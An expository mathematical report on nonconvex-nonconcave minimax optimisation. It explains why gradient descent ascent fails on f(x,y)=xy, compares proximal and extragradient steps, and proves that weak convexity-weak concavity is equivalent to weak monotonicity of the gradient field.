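# Weak convexity, weak concavity and monotone gradients in nonconvex-nonconcave minimax optimisation

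## What is a minimax problem, and why can gradient methods fail on one?

A minimax problem is an optimisation problem in which two sets of variables work against each other. One player picks x from a set X and wants a function f(x, y) to be small. The other picks y from a set Y and wants the same f(x, y) to be large. The usual notation is

min over x in X, max over y in Y, of f(x, y).

In game theory, a minimax problem is a two-player zero-sum game in which the first player pays the second the amount f. Choudhury (2025) explains in *Next-Generation Iterative Algorithms for Large-Scale Min-Max Optimization* that constrained optimisation leads to the same form. To minimise g(x) subject to Ax = b, one can solve the minimax problem for g(x) + ⟨y, Ax − b⟩, where y weights violations of the constraint.

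Much of the current interest comes from machine learning. *Generative Adversarial Nets* (Goodfellow, Pouget-Abadie and colleagues, 2014) introduced the generative adversarial network (GAN), which pairs a generator network that turns random noise into fake data with a discriminator network that estimates whether a sample is real. Here x holds the generator's weights, y holds the discriminator's, and f measures how well the discriminator tells real from fake. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) formulated adversarial training as a minimax problem in which x holds a classifier's weights, y is an attacker's small change to each input, and f is the classifier's loss on the altered inputs.

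### What counts as a solution

The natural target is a saddle point, a pair (x\*, y\*) at which neither player gains by moving alone:

f(x\*, y) ≤ f(x\*, y\*) ≤ f(x, y\*) for every x in X and y in Y.

A saddle point need not exist. Daskalakis, Skoulakis and Zampetakis (2020), in *The Complexity of Constrained Min-Max Optimization*, give the example f(x, y) = (x − y)² with x and y both between 0 and 1. The minimiser's best choice is always x = y, but the maximiser can then increase f by moving y away from x, so no pair is optimal for both.

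Gradient methods therefore aim at something weaker. Write z = (x, y) for the two players' variables together, and define the joint gradient field

F(z) = (gradient of f in x, minus gradient of f in y).

The minus sign makes −F(z) point in the direction each player wants to move, downhill in x and uphill in y. A stationary point is a point where neither player has a feasible first-order improvement. Without constraints, this means F(z\*) = 0. With constraints, it means ⟨F(z\*), z − z\*⟩ ≥ 0 for every feasible z, so any move that would give a player a first-order improvement leaves the feasible set.

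Every saddle point is stationary, but the example above shows that the converse is false. At x = y = 1/2 the gradient of (x − y)² is zero, so the point is stationary, yet the maximiser could raise the value from 0 to 1/4 by moving y to either end of the interval. The first-order approximation at that point does not include this improvement.

The function f is convex-concave when it is convex in x for each fixed y (it bends upwards, like a bowl) and concave in y for each fixed x (it bends downwards, like a dome). For such a function, a zero gradient in x guarantees a minimum over x and a zero gradient in y guarantees a maximum over y, so every stationary point is a saddle point. Algorithms with good guarantees exist for this class of problems.

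If a GAN's generator could pick any distribution over samples and its discriminator any function, the game would be convex-concave, since f is linear in the generator's distribution and concave in the discriminator's output. Real training adjusts network weights, and the outputs depend on the weights in a complicated way, so this structure can be lost. The *NIPS 2016 Tutorial* (2017) notes that the original convergence results rely on convexity and so do not apply to updates of the weights. *Mathematical Programming in Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence* (2026) classifies neural GANs as nonconvex in the generator and nonconcave in the discriminator. Mądry and colleagues describe adversarial training the same way, though they found that gradient methods worked well on it in practice.

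Smoothness is a milder requirement. A function or field is L-Lipschitz if its output changes by at most L times the distance between inputs, and f is L-smooth if its gradient is L-Lipschitz. F is the gradient of f with some signs flipped, so F is L-Lipschitz whenever f is L-smooth. Smoothness limits how sharply f can bend, but not whether it bends up or down.

### Three ways to take a step

Gradient descent ascent (GDA) is the obvious method. Both players follow their own gradient at the same time, with step size η:

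z' = z − ηF(z).

The proximal step uses the field at the destination instead of the field at the start. From the current point w, with proximal parameter γ > 0, the new point w' solves

F(w') + (w' − w)/γ = 0, or equivalently w' = w − γF(w').

In the convex-concave case, a proximal step amounts to solving an easier minimax problem, whose objective is the original f plus a penalty of 1/(2γ) times the squared distance of x from its current value, minus the same penalty for y (Mokhtari, Ozdaglar and Pattathil, 2019, *A Unified Analysis of Extra-gradient and Optimistic Gradient Methods*). Because w' appears on both sides of the equation, computing the step usually means solving a small optimisation problem.

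Extragradient avoids solving that equation. It takes a trial step and then goes back and updates the original point with the field from the trial point:

trial point: w̄ = w − ηF(w), then w' = w − ηF(w̄).

GDA and extragradient both approximate the proximal step. We can solve the proximal equation by starting with the guess u = w and repeatedly replacing u by w − γF(u). If γL < 1, each round multiplies the error by at most γL, so the guesses converge to the proximal step. One round gives GDA, and two give extragradient. Both take less computation than the proximal step. GDA takes the least, but it is also less accurate than extragradient, and that difference matters a great deal.

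### The example f(x, y) = xy

Let f(x, y) = xy for real x and y. This problem is well behaved. The function is linear in each variable, so it is convex-concave, and it is 1-smooth. Its only stationary point, (0, 0), is also its only saddle point. *A Variational Inequality Perspective on Generative Adversarial Networks* (Gidel, Berard and colleagues, 2018) derives it as a simplified GAN in which both the generator and the discriminator are linear.

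Here F(x, y) = (y, −x), and GDA becomes

x' = x − ηy, y' = y + ηx.

Squaring and adding gives x'² + y'² = (1 + η²)(x² + y²), so every step multiplies the distance to the solution by √(1 + η²). For the proximal step, solving x' = x − γy' and y' = y + γx' gives

x' = (x − γy)/(1 + γ²), y' = (y + γx)/(1 + γ²).

The proximal point step with step size η is the GDA step divided by 1 + η², and it divides the distance to the solution by √(1 + η²). For extragradient, Gidel and colleagues show that each step multiplies the squared distance by 1 − η² + η⁴, which is below 1 whenever η is below 1. These are the first three terms of the series for 1/(1 + η²), the factor by which a proximal point step multiplies the squared distance.

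With η = γ = 0.5 and a start at (1, 0), the first few iterates are these (rounded):

| Step | GDA | Distance | Proximal step | Distance | Extragradient | Distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (1, 0) | 1 | (1, 0) | 1 | (1, 0) | 1 |
| 1 | (1, 0.5) | 1.118 | (0.8, 0.4) | 0.894 | (0.75, 0.5) | 0.901 |
| 2 | (0.75, 1) | 1.25 | (0.48, 0.64) | 0.8 | (0.313, 0.75) | 0.813 |
| 3 | (0.25, 1.375) | 1.398 | (0.128, 0.704) | 0.716 | (−0.141, 0.719) | 0.732 |
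| 4 | (−0.438, 1.5) | 1.563 | (−0.179, 0.614) | 0.64 | (−0.465, 0.469) | 0.660 |

GDA spirals away from the origin, while the proximal method and extragradient spiral towards it. After 20 steps, GDA is at distance 9.3, the proximal method at 0.11 and extragradient at 0.13.

GDA still diverges with a smaller step size. With η = 0.01, the distance from the origin doubles in about 14,000 steps. Updating y after x, using the new x, doesn't make the iterates converge either. The quantity x² − ηxy + y² then stays constant, so for η below 2 the iterates keep moving around an ellipse and never reach the origin. Gidel and colleagues show that the average of these alternating iterates approaches the origin, while the average of the simultaneous GDA iterates diverges. Averaging is little help for a GAN, though, because an average of network weights from different moments in training may not be a sensible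 network.

GDA can still converge on xy if x and y have separate step sizes, α and β, that change over time and are sometimes negative, as Shugart and Altschuler (2025) show in *Negative Stepsizes Make Gradient-Descent-Ascent Converge*. They prove that all three conditions are necessary on this problem. If α and β are both non-negative, the matrix of the GDA update has determinant 1 + αβ, so no step can shrink the area of a patch of starting points. But with α = 0.5 and β = −0.5, and the signs swapped on the next step, the iterates go from (1, 0) to (1, −0.5) and then to (0.75, 0). Each further pair of steps again multiplies both coordinates by 0.75. With a single step size η for both players, GDA still fails, because each step multiplies the distance from the origin by √(1 + η²), even if η is negative or changes between steps.

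### Why minimisation does not have this problem

Nothing like this happens when a single player minimises an L-smooth function g. A gradient step w' = w − ∇g(w)/L satisfies

g(w') ≤ g(w) − |∇g(w)|²/(2L),

where ∇g is the gradient of g. The value of g falls at every step unless the gradient is already zero, and a large gradient forces a large fall. If g can't go below some number g_min, the falls have to add up to no more than g(w₀) − g_min, so among the first T steps there must be one with |∇g|² ≤ 2L(g(w₀) − g_min)/T. A gradient of size ε therefore takes at most on the order of 1/ε² steps. The argument never uses convexity. This is why nonconvex minimisation is manageable, at least for anyone content with a stationary point.

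In a minimax problem, f can't be used to measure progress. To first order, a GDA step changes f by −η|∇ₓf|² + η|∇ᵧf|², where ∇ₓf and ∇ᵧf are the gradients in x and in y, so the minimiser's update lowers f and the maximiser's raises it. In the GDA column of the table, xy takes the values 0, 0.5, 0.75, 0.34 and −0.66. These values reflect which player has recently gained more, but not whether the pair is approaching a solution.

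Daskalakis and colleagues trace the difference to paths along which some player improves at each move. If both players minimise f, such a path can never return to its start, because f drops at every move, but if they are opponents, it can. Take f = xy and let the players move in turn among the four corners where x and y are each 1 or −1. From (1, 1), where f = 1, the minimiser switches x and gets −1, then the maximiser switches y and gets back to 1. After each player switches once more, they are back at (1, 1), although each improved with every move. *The Complexity of Min-Max Optimization with Product Constraints* (Bernasconi and Castiglioni, 2026) shows that this is a general feature of nonconvex-nonconcave problems. Gradient descent has a potential function, a quantity that falls until the method stops, but GDA in general has none, and finding even a stationary point is computationally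 hard.

So the proof needs something else to track, and the usual candidate is the distance to a solution z\*. For GDA without constraints, expanding the square gives

|z' − z\*|² = |z − z\*|² − 2η⟨F(z), z − z\*⟩ + η²|F(z)|².

The last term always increases the distance to the solution. Only the middle term can reduce it, and it does so when −F(z) points at least partly towards the solution. On xy, ⟨F(z), z⟩ = yx − xy = 0, so the field is at right angles to the direction of the solution at every point, and GDA moves away from the solution. Curvature of the right sign would make the inner product positive. For f = x²/4 + xy − y²/4, ⟨F(z), z⟩ is half the squared distance to the solution, and GDA with η = 0.5 multiplies the squared distance by 0.8125 at each step.

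For the proximal step, the same expansion starts from w = w' + γF(w'):

|w − z\*|² = |w' − z\*|² + 2γ⟨F(w'), w' − z\*⟩ + γ²|F(w')|².

The squared term now reduces the distance to the solution, and on xy, where the middle term vanishes, it accounts for all of the progress. But if ⟨F(w'), w' − z\*⟩ is negative enough, the proximal step also moves away from the solution, and smoothness doesn't rule this out. Grimmer, Lu and colleagues (2020) show in *The Landscape of the Proximal Point Method for Nonconvex-Nonconcave Minimax Optimization* that the method can converge, cycle or diverge, depending on the problem.

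### Two assumptions about f and F

An assumption about F therefore has to take the place of the falling function value used in minimisation. One common assumption limits how far f can curve in the wrong direction. Under weak convexity, f can curve downwards in x, but adding one fixed quadratic bowl in x makes it convex in x for every y. Weak concavity is the corresponding condition for the maximiser. Adding one fixed upside-down bowl in y makes f concave in y for every x. Liu, Rafique and colleagues (2018) assume both conditions in *First-order Convergence Theory for Weakly-Convex-Weakly-Concave Min-max Problems* and point out that GANs with smooth networks can satisfy them.

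The other assumption is about the field itself. The field is monotone if any two points moving along −F never get further apart. Weaker versions let the points separate, but only at a limited rate.

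## What does it mean for a function to be weakly convex in one argument and weakly concave in the other?

Start with a function g of a single set of variables x. For a number ρ ≥ 0, g is ρ-weakly convex if

g(x) + (ρ/2)|x|²

is convex. The number ρ is the modulus. With ρ = 0 this is ordinary convexity, and a larger ρ leaves room for more downward bending. The function g is ρ-weakly concave if −g is ρ-weakly convex. Some authors use the names paraconvex or semiconvex instead, as *Forward-Backward algorithms for weakly convex problems* (2023) notes.

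A minimax objective f is ρ-weakly convex-weakly concave if f(x, y) + (ρ/2)|x|² is convex in x for every fixed y in Y, and f(x, y) − (ρ/2)|y|² is concave in y for every fixed x in X.

### Equivalent forms

The added quadratic makes for a short definition, but proofs mostly use other forms. All of them come from simple algebra.

Take two points x and x' and a weight λ between 0 and 1. Expanding the squares shows that

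λ|x|² + (1 − λ)|x'|² − |λx + (1 − λ)x'|² = λ(1 − λ)|x − x'|².

Now write out the convexity of g + (ρ/2)|x|² and move the quadratic terms to the right-hand side. The identity turns them into a single term:

g(λx + (1 − λ)x') ≤ λg(x) + (1 − λ)g(x') + (ρ/2)λ(1 − λ)|x − x'|².

The graph of a convex function never rises above the chord between two of its points. The graph of a ρ-weakly convex function can rise above it, but at the midpoint by no more than ρ/8 times the squared distance between the points. (Conventions differ here. Shumaylov, Budd and colleagues (2023), in *Provably Convergent Data-Driven Convex-Nonconvex Regularization*, leave out the factor 1/2 on the last term, so their modulus is half of the one above.)

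The next form uses gradients. A differentiable function is convex exactly when its graph lies above all its tangents. The gradient of g + (ρ/2)|x|² is ∇g(x) + ρx, so lying above the tangents means

g(x') + (ρ/2)|x'|² ≥ g(x) + (ρ/2)|x|² + ⟨∇g(x) + ρx, x' − x⟩.

The quadratic terms again combine into one square, which leaves the subgradient inequality:

g(x') ≥ g(x) + ⟨∇g(x), x' − x⟩ − (ρ/2)|x' − x|².

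At every point, a downward-opening parabola with the same slope as g fits underneath the whole graph. Reversing the algebra shows that if this inequality holds for all pairs of points, g is weakly convex.

If g has second derivatives, weak convexity is easiest to check from the Hessian, the matrix of those derivatives. The Hessian of (ρ/2)|x|² is ρI, where I is the identity matrix, so g is ρ-weakly convex exactly when its Hessian is at least −ρI everywhere. This means that the second derivative of g along any unit direction is at least −ρ.

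Only the Hessian form requires smoothness. At a kink, subgradients replace the gradient. A subgradient of g at x is a vector v for which the linear function g(x) + ⟨v, x' − x⟩ stays below g near x, up to an error that vanishes faster than |x' − x|. The subgradients of |x| at 0 are all the numbers from −1 to 1. Davis and Drusvyatskiy (2018), in *Stochastic model-based minimization of weakly convex functions*, prove that the added quadratic, the chord inequality and the subgradient inequality remain equivalent for nonsmooth functions. They also prove that these are equivalent to a lower bound on how the subgradients at two points can differ, which is weak monotonicity for a single player.

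### Each argument separately

A twice-differentiable f is ρ-weakly convex in x and ρ-weakly concave in y when the xx-block of its Hessian is at least −ρI and the yy-block is at most ρI. Grimmer and colleagues use this as their definition. The condition doesn't restrict the block of mixed derivatives, which measures how strongly each player's gradient depends on the other player's variables.

The simplest function that shows this is

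f(x, y) = −(ρ/2)x² + a·xy + (ρ/2)y², with x and y real numbers.

The curvature of f has the wrong sign for both players, since f is concave in x and convex in y. Adding (ρ/2)x² leaves a function that is linear in x, and subtracting (ρ/2)y² leaves one that is linear in y, so f is ρ-weakly convex-weakly concave for every value of a. The smoothness constant grows with |a|, because the Hessian has eigenvalues ±√(ρ² + a²) and therefore L = √(ρ² + a²).

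Weak convexity in x and weak concavity in y is also a different condition from joint weak convexity in (x, y). The function xy is linear in each argument, so its modulus is 0 in each, but it is not jointly convex because it equals −x² along the line y = −x.

The two players can have different moduli, ρ₁ for x and ρ₂ for y, and both conditions then hold with the larger of the two. In *Semi-Anchored Multi-Step Gradient Descent Ascent Method*, Lee and Kim (2022) use separate constants to bound how fast each player's gradient changes with that player's own variables and with the opponent's. Their modulus for the joint gradient field is the larger of the two own-variable constants.

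The same modulus in x must hold for every y. For example, the function f(x, y) = −yx² with y ≥ 0 is weakly convex in x with modulus 2y for each fixed y, but no single ρ works for all y. If Y is the interval from 0 to 1, then ρ = 2 is enough.

### Which functions qualify

The second derivative of cos x is −cos x, which never falls below −1 and reaches −1 at x = 0. So cos x is 1-weakly convex, and no smaller modulus works. It is also 1-weakly concave, since its second derivative never exceeds 1.

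The function −x⁴ has second derivative −12x², which has no lower bound, so no ρ works on the whole line. But ρ = 12R² works on the interval from −R to R. *On the Uniform Convergence of Subdifferentials in Stochastic Optimization and Learning* (2024) calls functions with a finite modulus near each point locally weakly convex. The difference between local and global weak convexity matters even for smooth neural networks. A two-layer linear network with one weight per layer, input 1 and target 1 has squared loss (1 − w₁w₂)². At the point (t, −t), the second derivative of this loss along the diagonal direction is −2(1 + t²), which falls without limit as t grows, so no finite ρ works unless the weights are bounded.

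The function −|x| fails everywhere near 0. Apply the chord inequality to the points −ε and ε, whose midpoint is 0:

0 ≤ −ε + (ρ/8)(2ε)², which means ρ ≥ 2/ε.

As ε shrinks, the right-hand side grows without limit, so no ρ works. Adding a quadratic can't straighten out the corner, because the quadratic is flat at its lowest point. Shumaylov and colleagues extend this argument to prove that a continuous piecewise linear function with finitely many pieces is weakly convex only if it is convex. A network with ReLU activations, which replace negative numbers with zero, is a piecewise linear function of this kind in its inputs.

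The training loss can have the same problem as a function of the weights. For example, suppose a model with one weight w outputs max(w, 0) and the target is 1. The squared loss (1 − max(w, 0))² has slope 0 just to the left of w = 0 and −2 just to the right. The slope drops at the kink, as it does for −|x|, so the loss isn't weakly convex. *Understanding Notions of Stationarity in Non-Smooth Optimization* (2020) notes that training objectives for networks with nonsmooth activations typically have such downward-facing cusps.

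A weakly convex function can have kinks where its slope rises. For example, |x² − 1| is 2-weakly convex because its second derivative is −2 between −1 and 1 and positive outside that interval, and its slope rises at the kinks at both ends. Weak concavity in the maximiser's variable y instead allows kinks where the slope falls, so f can have a kink like that of −|y| in y but not one like that of |y|.

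### Rules for building such functions

Checking every pair of points is rarely practical. Liu and colleagues prove three rules that cover many objectives by their structure.

**Smooth functions.** If f is L-smooth, it is L-weakly convex-weakly concave. Fix y and write g(x) = f(x, y). Then g(x') − g(x) − ⟨∇g(x), x' − x⟩ equals the integral, for t from 0 to 1, of

⟨∇g(x + t(x' − x)) − ∇g(x), x' − x⟩.

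Smoothness means that the two gradients differ by at most Lt|x' − x|, so the integrand is at least −Lt|x' − x|² and the integral is at least −(L/2)|x' − x|². This gives the subgradient inequality with ρ = L. The same argument applied to −f as a function of y shows that f is weakly concave in y.

**A convex function of a smooth map.** Let g be a smooth map whose matrix of first derivatives J is L-Lipschitz, and let φ be convex and M-Lipschitz. Then φ(g(x)) is LM-weakly convex, even if φ has kinks. Convexity of φ gives

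φ(g(x')) ≥ φ(g(x)) + ⟨w, g(x') − g(x)⟩

for a subgradient w of φ at g(x), and |w| ≤ M because φ is M-Lipschitz. Replacing g(x') − g(x) by its linear approximation J(x)(x' − x) creates an error of at most (L/2)|x' − x|². Multiplied by |w|, the error is at most (LM/2)|x' − x|², and the result is the subgradient inequality with ρ = LM. For |x² − 1|, φ is the absolute value, with M = 1, and g(x) = x² − 1 has derivative 2x, with L = 2. The rule gives ρ = 2, which is exact.

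A minimax version is f(x, y) = xᵀAy + φ(g(x)) − ψ(h(y)), where A is a matrix, and ψ and h satisfy the same conditions as φ and g. The term xᵀAy is linear in each argument, so it doesn't affect either modulus.

**A smooth increasing function of a difference.** Let f(x, y) = φ(g(x) − h(y)), where φ is an L-smooth, non-decreasing function of one number, and g and h are convex with Lipschitz constants G₁ and G₂. Then f is LG₁²-weakly convex in x and LG₂²-weakly concave in y. To see why, fix y and let s and s' be the values of g − h at x and x'. Smoothness of φ gives

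φ(s') ≥ φ(s) + φ'(s)(s' − s) − (L/2)(s' − s)².

Here s' − s = g(x') − g(x), which is at least ⟨v, x' − x⟩ for any subgradient v of g at x, because g is convex. Since φ'(s) ≥ 0, multiplying by it preserves the inequality. The squared term is at most G₁²|x' − x|², so the subgradient inequality holds with ρ = LG₁². For y, all the inequalities reverse, because h enters with a minus sign.

An example is f(x, y) = σ(|x| − |y|), where σ(s) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˢ) is the logistic function. The second derivative of σ is below 0.1 in absolute value everywhere, so f is 0.1-weakly convex-weakly concave despite its kinks. The rule requires φ to be non-decreasing. With φ(s) = −s, f becomes −|x| + |y|, which is neither weakly convex in x nor weakly concave in y.

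### When the assumption says something

Most analyses of gradient methods already assume that f is L-smooth, and every L-smooth function is weakly convex-weakly concave with ρ = L. Assuming weak convexity and weak concavity for some unspecified ρ therefore adds no restriction beyond L-smoothness.

A value of ρ far below L shows that the wrong-signed curvature is small relative to L. Paquette, Lin and colleagues (2017), in *Catalyst Acceleration for Gradient-Based Non-Convex Optimization*, point out that many smooth functions have such a ρ. In the quadratic example with ρ = 0.1 and a = 1, L is 1.005, about ten times ρ, because nearly all of the change in the gradient comes from the interaction between the players.

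The gap matters for the proximal step, which puts a quadratic penalty of weight 1/(2γ) on each player's move. If γ < 1/ρ, the penalties outweigh the wrong-signed curvature, and the penalised problem is strongly convex for the minimiser and strongly concave for the maximiser. (A function is strongly convex if subtracting some positive multiple of ‖x‖² leaves it convex.) The penalised problem then has exactly one solution, even though f is nonconvex-nonconcave. In the quadratic example, the modulus guarantees a unique solution for any γ below 10, while smoothness alone guarantees one only for γ below about 1.

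The condition also restricts nonsmooth functions, because it rules out downward kinks like the one in −|x|. This makes minimisation much easier. Davis and Drusvyatskiy prove that, for a weakly convex function with bounded subgradients, a simple subgradient method gets close to a point with a subgradient of size ε in on the order of 1/ε⁴ steps, regardless of the dimension. If the function is merely Lipschitz, the worst-case number of steps for the same task grows exponentially with the dimension, even for randomised methods. Ding and Yuan (2026), in *Exponential Deterministic Query Complexity of Goldstein Stationarity*, credit this lower bound to Kornowski and Shamir.

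Ding and Yuan show that deterministic methods can still need a number of queries exponential in the dimension d when the target is easier, namely a point where some weighted average of the subgradients at points within distance δ has size at most ε. With a Lipschitz constant of 1, a starting value at most 1 above the infimum, δ = 1/2 and ε = 1/8, any deterministic method needs at least (7/2)^((d−2)/2) queries in the worst case. For d = 100 that is more than 10²⁶. Randomised methods reach the same target with a number of queries that doesn't grow with d.

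### Nearly stationary points

For nonsmooth functions, the goal is to get close to a point with a small subgradient, because the subgradient at the iterate itself can stay large even as the iterate approaches a minimiser. The slope of |x| has size 1 everywhere except at 0, so it is the same size at distance 10⁻⁶ from the minimiser as at distance 100. The function |x² − 1| has the same problem. *Efficiency of minimizing compositions of convex functions and smooth maps* (2016) considers a method that replaces x² − 1 inside the absolute value by its tangent at the current point and then takes a proximal step. From any start above 1, the iterates decrease to the minimiser at 1, but the derivative at the iterates tends to 2.

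The usual remedy is the Moreau envelope of g,

g_γ(x) = the minimum over u of g(u) + |u − x|²/(2γ).

If g is ρ-weakly convex and γ < 1/ρ, the function inside the minimum is strongly convex in u, so it has a single minimiser x̂, the proximal point of x. The envelope is then differentiable even where g isn't, with gradient

∇g_γ(x) = (x − x̂)/γ.

The envelope of |x| is x²/(2γ) when |x| ≤ γ and |x| − γ/2 otherwise, so a small parabola replaces the kink. *On the Moreau envelope properties of weakly convex functions* (Renaud, Leclaire and Papadakis, 2025) collects proofs that g and its envelope have the same minimum value, minimisers and critical points.

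The envelope smooths g but doesn't make it convex. Renaud and colleagues calculate that the envelope of −(ρ/2)|x|² is −(ρ/2)|x|²/(1 − γρ), which curves downward more sharply than the original. This downward curvature grows without limit as γ approaches 1/ρ.

A small envelope gradient certifies that a good point is nearby. The proximal point x̂ satisfies

- |x̂ − x| = γ|∇g_γ(x)|, so it is close to x;
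- g(x̂) ≤ g(x), so it is no worse;
- some subgradient of g at x̂ has size at most |∇g_γ(x)|.

A point x with |∇g_γ(x)| ≤ ε is nearly stationary, even if the ordinary gradient there is large. For example, g(x) = |x² − 1| has derivative 2.002 at x = 1.001, but with γ = 0.25 the proximal point x̂ is exactly 1, so the envelope gradient is (x − x̂)/γ = 0.001/0.25 = 0.004. The algorithm never has to compute x̂, which is used only to show that x is a good answer. If g is L-smooth, a small envelope gradient also implies a small ordinary gradient, because ∇g(x̂) = (x − x̂)/γ and moving from x̂ to x changes the gradient by at most L|x − x̂|. The size of the ordinary gradient at x is therefore at most (1 + γL) times that of the envelope gradient.

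The envelope also restores the falling quantity that makes minimisation manageable. Take a step x' = x − αv, where v is a subgradient of g at x with |v| ≤ M. Because g_γ(x') is a minimum over u, using the old proximal point x̂ as u can only overestimate it:

g_γ(x') ≤ g(x̂) + |x̂ − x'|²/(2γ) ≤ g_γ(x) + (α/γ)⟨v, x̂ − x⟩ + α²M²/(2γ).

The subgradient inequality and the strong convexity of the proximal problem together give ⟨v, x̂ − x⟩ ≤ −(1/γ − ρ)|x̂ − x|², so −v points partly towards x̂. Each step therefore lowers the envelope by at least α(1 − γρ)|∇g_γ(x)|², minus a small error α²M²/(2γ). Davis and Drusvyatskiy prove that the same bound holds on average for random subgradients. Summing over T steps, with α proportional to 1/√T, gives an average squared envelope gradient of order 1/√T, so order 1/ε⁴ steps are enough to reach an envelope gradient of size ε.

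For minimax problems, Liu and colleagues define a nearly ε-stationary point in the same way. A point w is nearly ε-stationary if there is a point w̄, at a distance of order ε from w, where the stationarity condition fails by at most ε. The proximal step from w gives such a w̄ when the step is short, because its equation can be rearranged to F(w̄) = (w − w̄)/γ, so the field is small at w̄. If f has kinks, F(w̄) is one of the possible combinations of subgradients. For example, let f(x, y) = |x| + xy − |y|, w = (0.001, 0.002) and γ = 0.5. The field at w has size about 1.4, but the proximal step lands exactly on the saddle point (0, 0), and |w − w̄|/γ is about 0.0045.

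The definition of the Moreau envelope extends to two players, but the argument that the envelope decreases does not. Grimmer and colleagues study the saddle envelope, defined as the minimum over u of the maximum over v of f(u, v) + |u − x|²/(2γ) − |v − y|²/(2γ). It has the same stationary points as f when γ < 1/ρ. But substituting the old proximal pair into the objective at the new point overestimates the minimum over u and underestimates the maximum over v, so the result is neither an upper nor a lower bound on the new envelope value.

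## How do weak convexity and weak concavity show up in the gradient field?

No function value falls reliably from step to step in a minimax problem, so proofs track distances between points instead. How those distances change depends on how the joint gradient field F differs between two points z and z'. The relevant quantity is the inner product ⟨F(z) − F(z'), z − z'⟩. The field F is

- monotone if ⟨F(z) − F(z'), z − z'⟩ ≥ 0 for all z and z';
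- μ-strongly monotone, for some μ > 0, if ⟨F(z) − F(z'), z − z'⟩ ≥ μ|z − z'|²;
- ρ-weakly monotone, for some ρ ≥ 0, if ⟨F(z) − F(z'), z − z'⟩ ≥ −ρ|z − z'|².

Suppose two points z and z' move continuously, each with velocity −F at its current position. Their squared distance changes at the rate −2⟨F(z) − F(z'), z − z'⟩. If F is monotone, the distance never grows. If F is μ-strongly monotone, the distance shrinks at least as fast as e^(−μt), where t is time, and if F is ρ-weakly monotone, it grows no faster than e^(ρt). With finite steps, the distance can grow even when F is monotone. For example, GDA moves away from the solution of xy, whose field is monotone.

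Every L-Lipschitz field is L-weakly monotone, because ⟨F(z) − F(z'), z − z'⟩ ≥ −|F(z) − F(z')||z − z'| ≥ −L|z − z'|². Anagnostides and Panageas (2021), in *Frequency-Domain Representation of First-Order Methods*, write "μ-monotone" for what this report calls μ-strongly monotone, so a number in front of "monotone" can measure how strongly monotone a field is rather than how far it is from being monotone.

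### The equivalence and its proof

Liu and colleagues prove that f is ρ-weakly convex-weakly concave exactly when F is ρ-weakly monotone. The modulus is the same on both sides.

Start with a ρ-weakly convex-weakly concave f and take any two points z = (x, y) and z' = (x', y'). Write p and q for the gradients of f in x and in y at z, and p' and q' for the same gradients at z'. The subgradient inequality in x, applied once from each point, gives

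f(x', y) ≥ f(x, y) + ⟨p, x' − x⟩ − (ρ/2)|x − x'|²,

f(x, y') ≥ f(x', y') + ⟨p', x − x'⟩ − (ρ/2)|x − x'|².

Weak concavity in y gives two inequalities in the other direction:

f(x, y') ≤ f(x, y) + ⟨q, y' − y⟩ + (ρ/2)|y − y'|²,

f(x', y) ≤ f(x', y') + ⟨q', y − y'⟩ + (ρ/2)|y − y'|².

Multiply the last two by −1 and add all four. Each of the four function values now appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign on the same side, so they all cancel. What remains is

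⟨p − p', x − x'⟩ − ⟨q − q', y − y'⟩ ≥ −ρ|x − x'|² − ρ|y − y'|².

The left-hand side is ⟨F(z) − F(z'), z − z'⟩, because F contains the gradient in y with a minus sign. The right-hand side is −ρ|z − z'|², so F is ρ-weakly monotone.

For the converse, suppose F is ρ-weakly monotone and compare two points with the same y. The y-terms vanish, which leaves

⟨∇ₓf(x, y) − ∇ₓf(x', y), x − x'⟩ ≥ −ρ|x − x'|².

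The gradient in x of f(x, y) + (ρ/2)|x|² is therefore monotone for each fixed y. The slope of this function never decreases along any line in x, so the function is convex in x, which means that f is ρ-weakly convex in x. The same argument for two points with the same x shows that f is ρ-weakly concave in y. The argument also covers functions with kinks, if the inequality holds for every choice of subgradients.

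Setting ρ = 0 shows that F is monotone exactly when f is convex-concave, and replacing ρ by −μ shows that F is μ-strongly monotone exactly when f is μ-strongly convex in x and μ-strongly concave in y. Choudhury uses the same method, fixing one argument, to prove that strong monotonicity implies strong convexity-concavity. Adding (ρ/2)|x|² − (ρ/2)|y|² to f adds ρz to F, which turns a ρ-weakly monotone field into a monotone one. *Train simultaneously, generalize better* (2020) uses this shift in the opposite direction to reduce the strongly convex-strongly concave case to the convex-concave one.

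The convex-concave case is much older than the weakly convex-weakly concave one. *Monotone Operator Theory in Convex Optimization* (2018) credits it to R. Tyrrell Rockafellar, who proved that the field is maximally monotone, meaning that adding another value to it at any point would break the monotonicity inequality.

### The interaction between the players cancels

If f has second derivatives, the Jacobian shows why the modulus of F depends only on each player's own curvature. The Jacobian J is the matrix of first derivatives of F. Its block rows are

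(H_xx, H_xy) and (−H_yx, −H_yy),

where H_xx and H_yy are the blocks of the Hessian of f for each player's own variables. H_xy holds the cross-derivatives, and H_yx is its transpose. For a small displacement v = (u, w), with u in the x-directions and w in the y-directions,

⟨v, Jv⟩ = uᵀH_xx u + uᵀH_xy w − wᵀH_yx u − wᵀH_yy w.

The two middle terms are equal with opposite signs, so they cancel. The difference F(z) − F(z') equals the average of J along the segment from z' to z, multiplied by z − z'. So F is ρ-weakly monotone exactly when ⟨v, Jv⟩ ≥ −ρ|v|² for every v at every point. Because the cross-derivatives cancel, this condition holds exactly when H_xx and −H_yy are at least −ρI everywhere.

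More generally, any square matrix J is the sum of a symmetric part (J + Jᵀ)/2 and an antisymmetric part A = (J − Jᵀ)/2, and *Differentiable Game Mechanics* (2019) uses this split to classify games. A contributes nothing to the inner product, because vᵀAv equals its own negative and is therefore zero. In a minimax problem, the symmetric part contains H_xx and −H_yy, and the antisymmetric part contains all the interaction terms. F is monotone exactly when the symmetric part has no negative eigenvalue at any point, and its weak monotonicity modulus is the size of the most negative eigenvalue.

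For functions of two real numbers, the symmetric part has just two entries, the second derivative in x and minus the second derivative in y. Here they are for the examples so far:

| f(x, y) | Symmetric part | Field |
|---|---|---|
| xy | 0 and 0 | monotone |
| x²/4 + xy − y²/4 | 1/2 and 1/2 | 1/2-strongly monotone |
| (x − y)² | 2 and −2 | 2-weakly monotone |
| −(ρ/2)x² + a·xy + (ρ/2)y² | −ρ and −ρ | ρ-weakly monotone |

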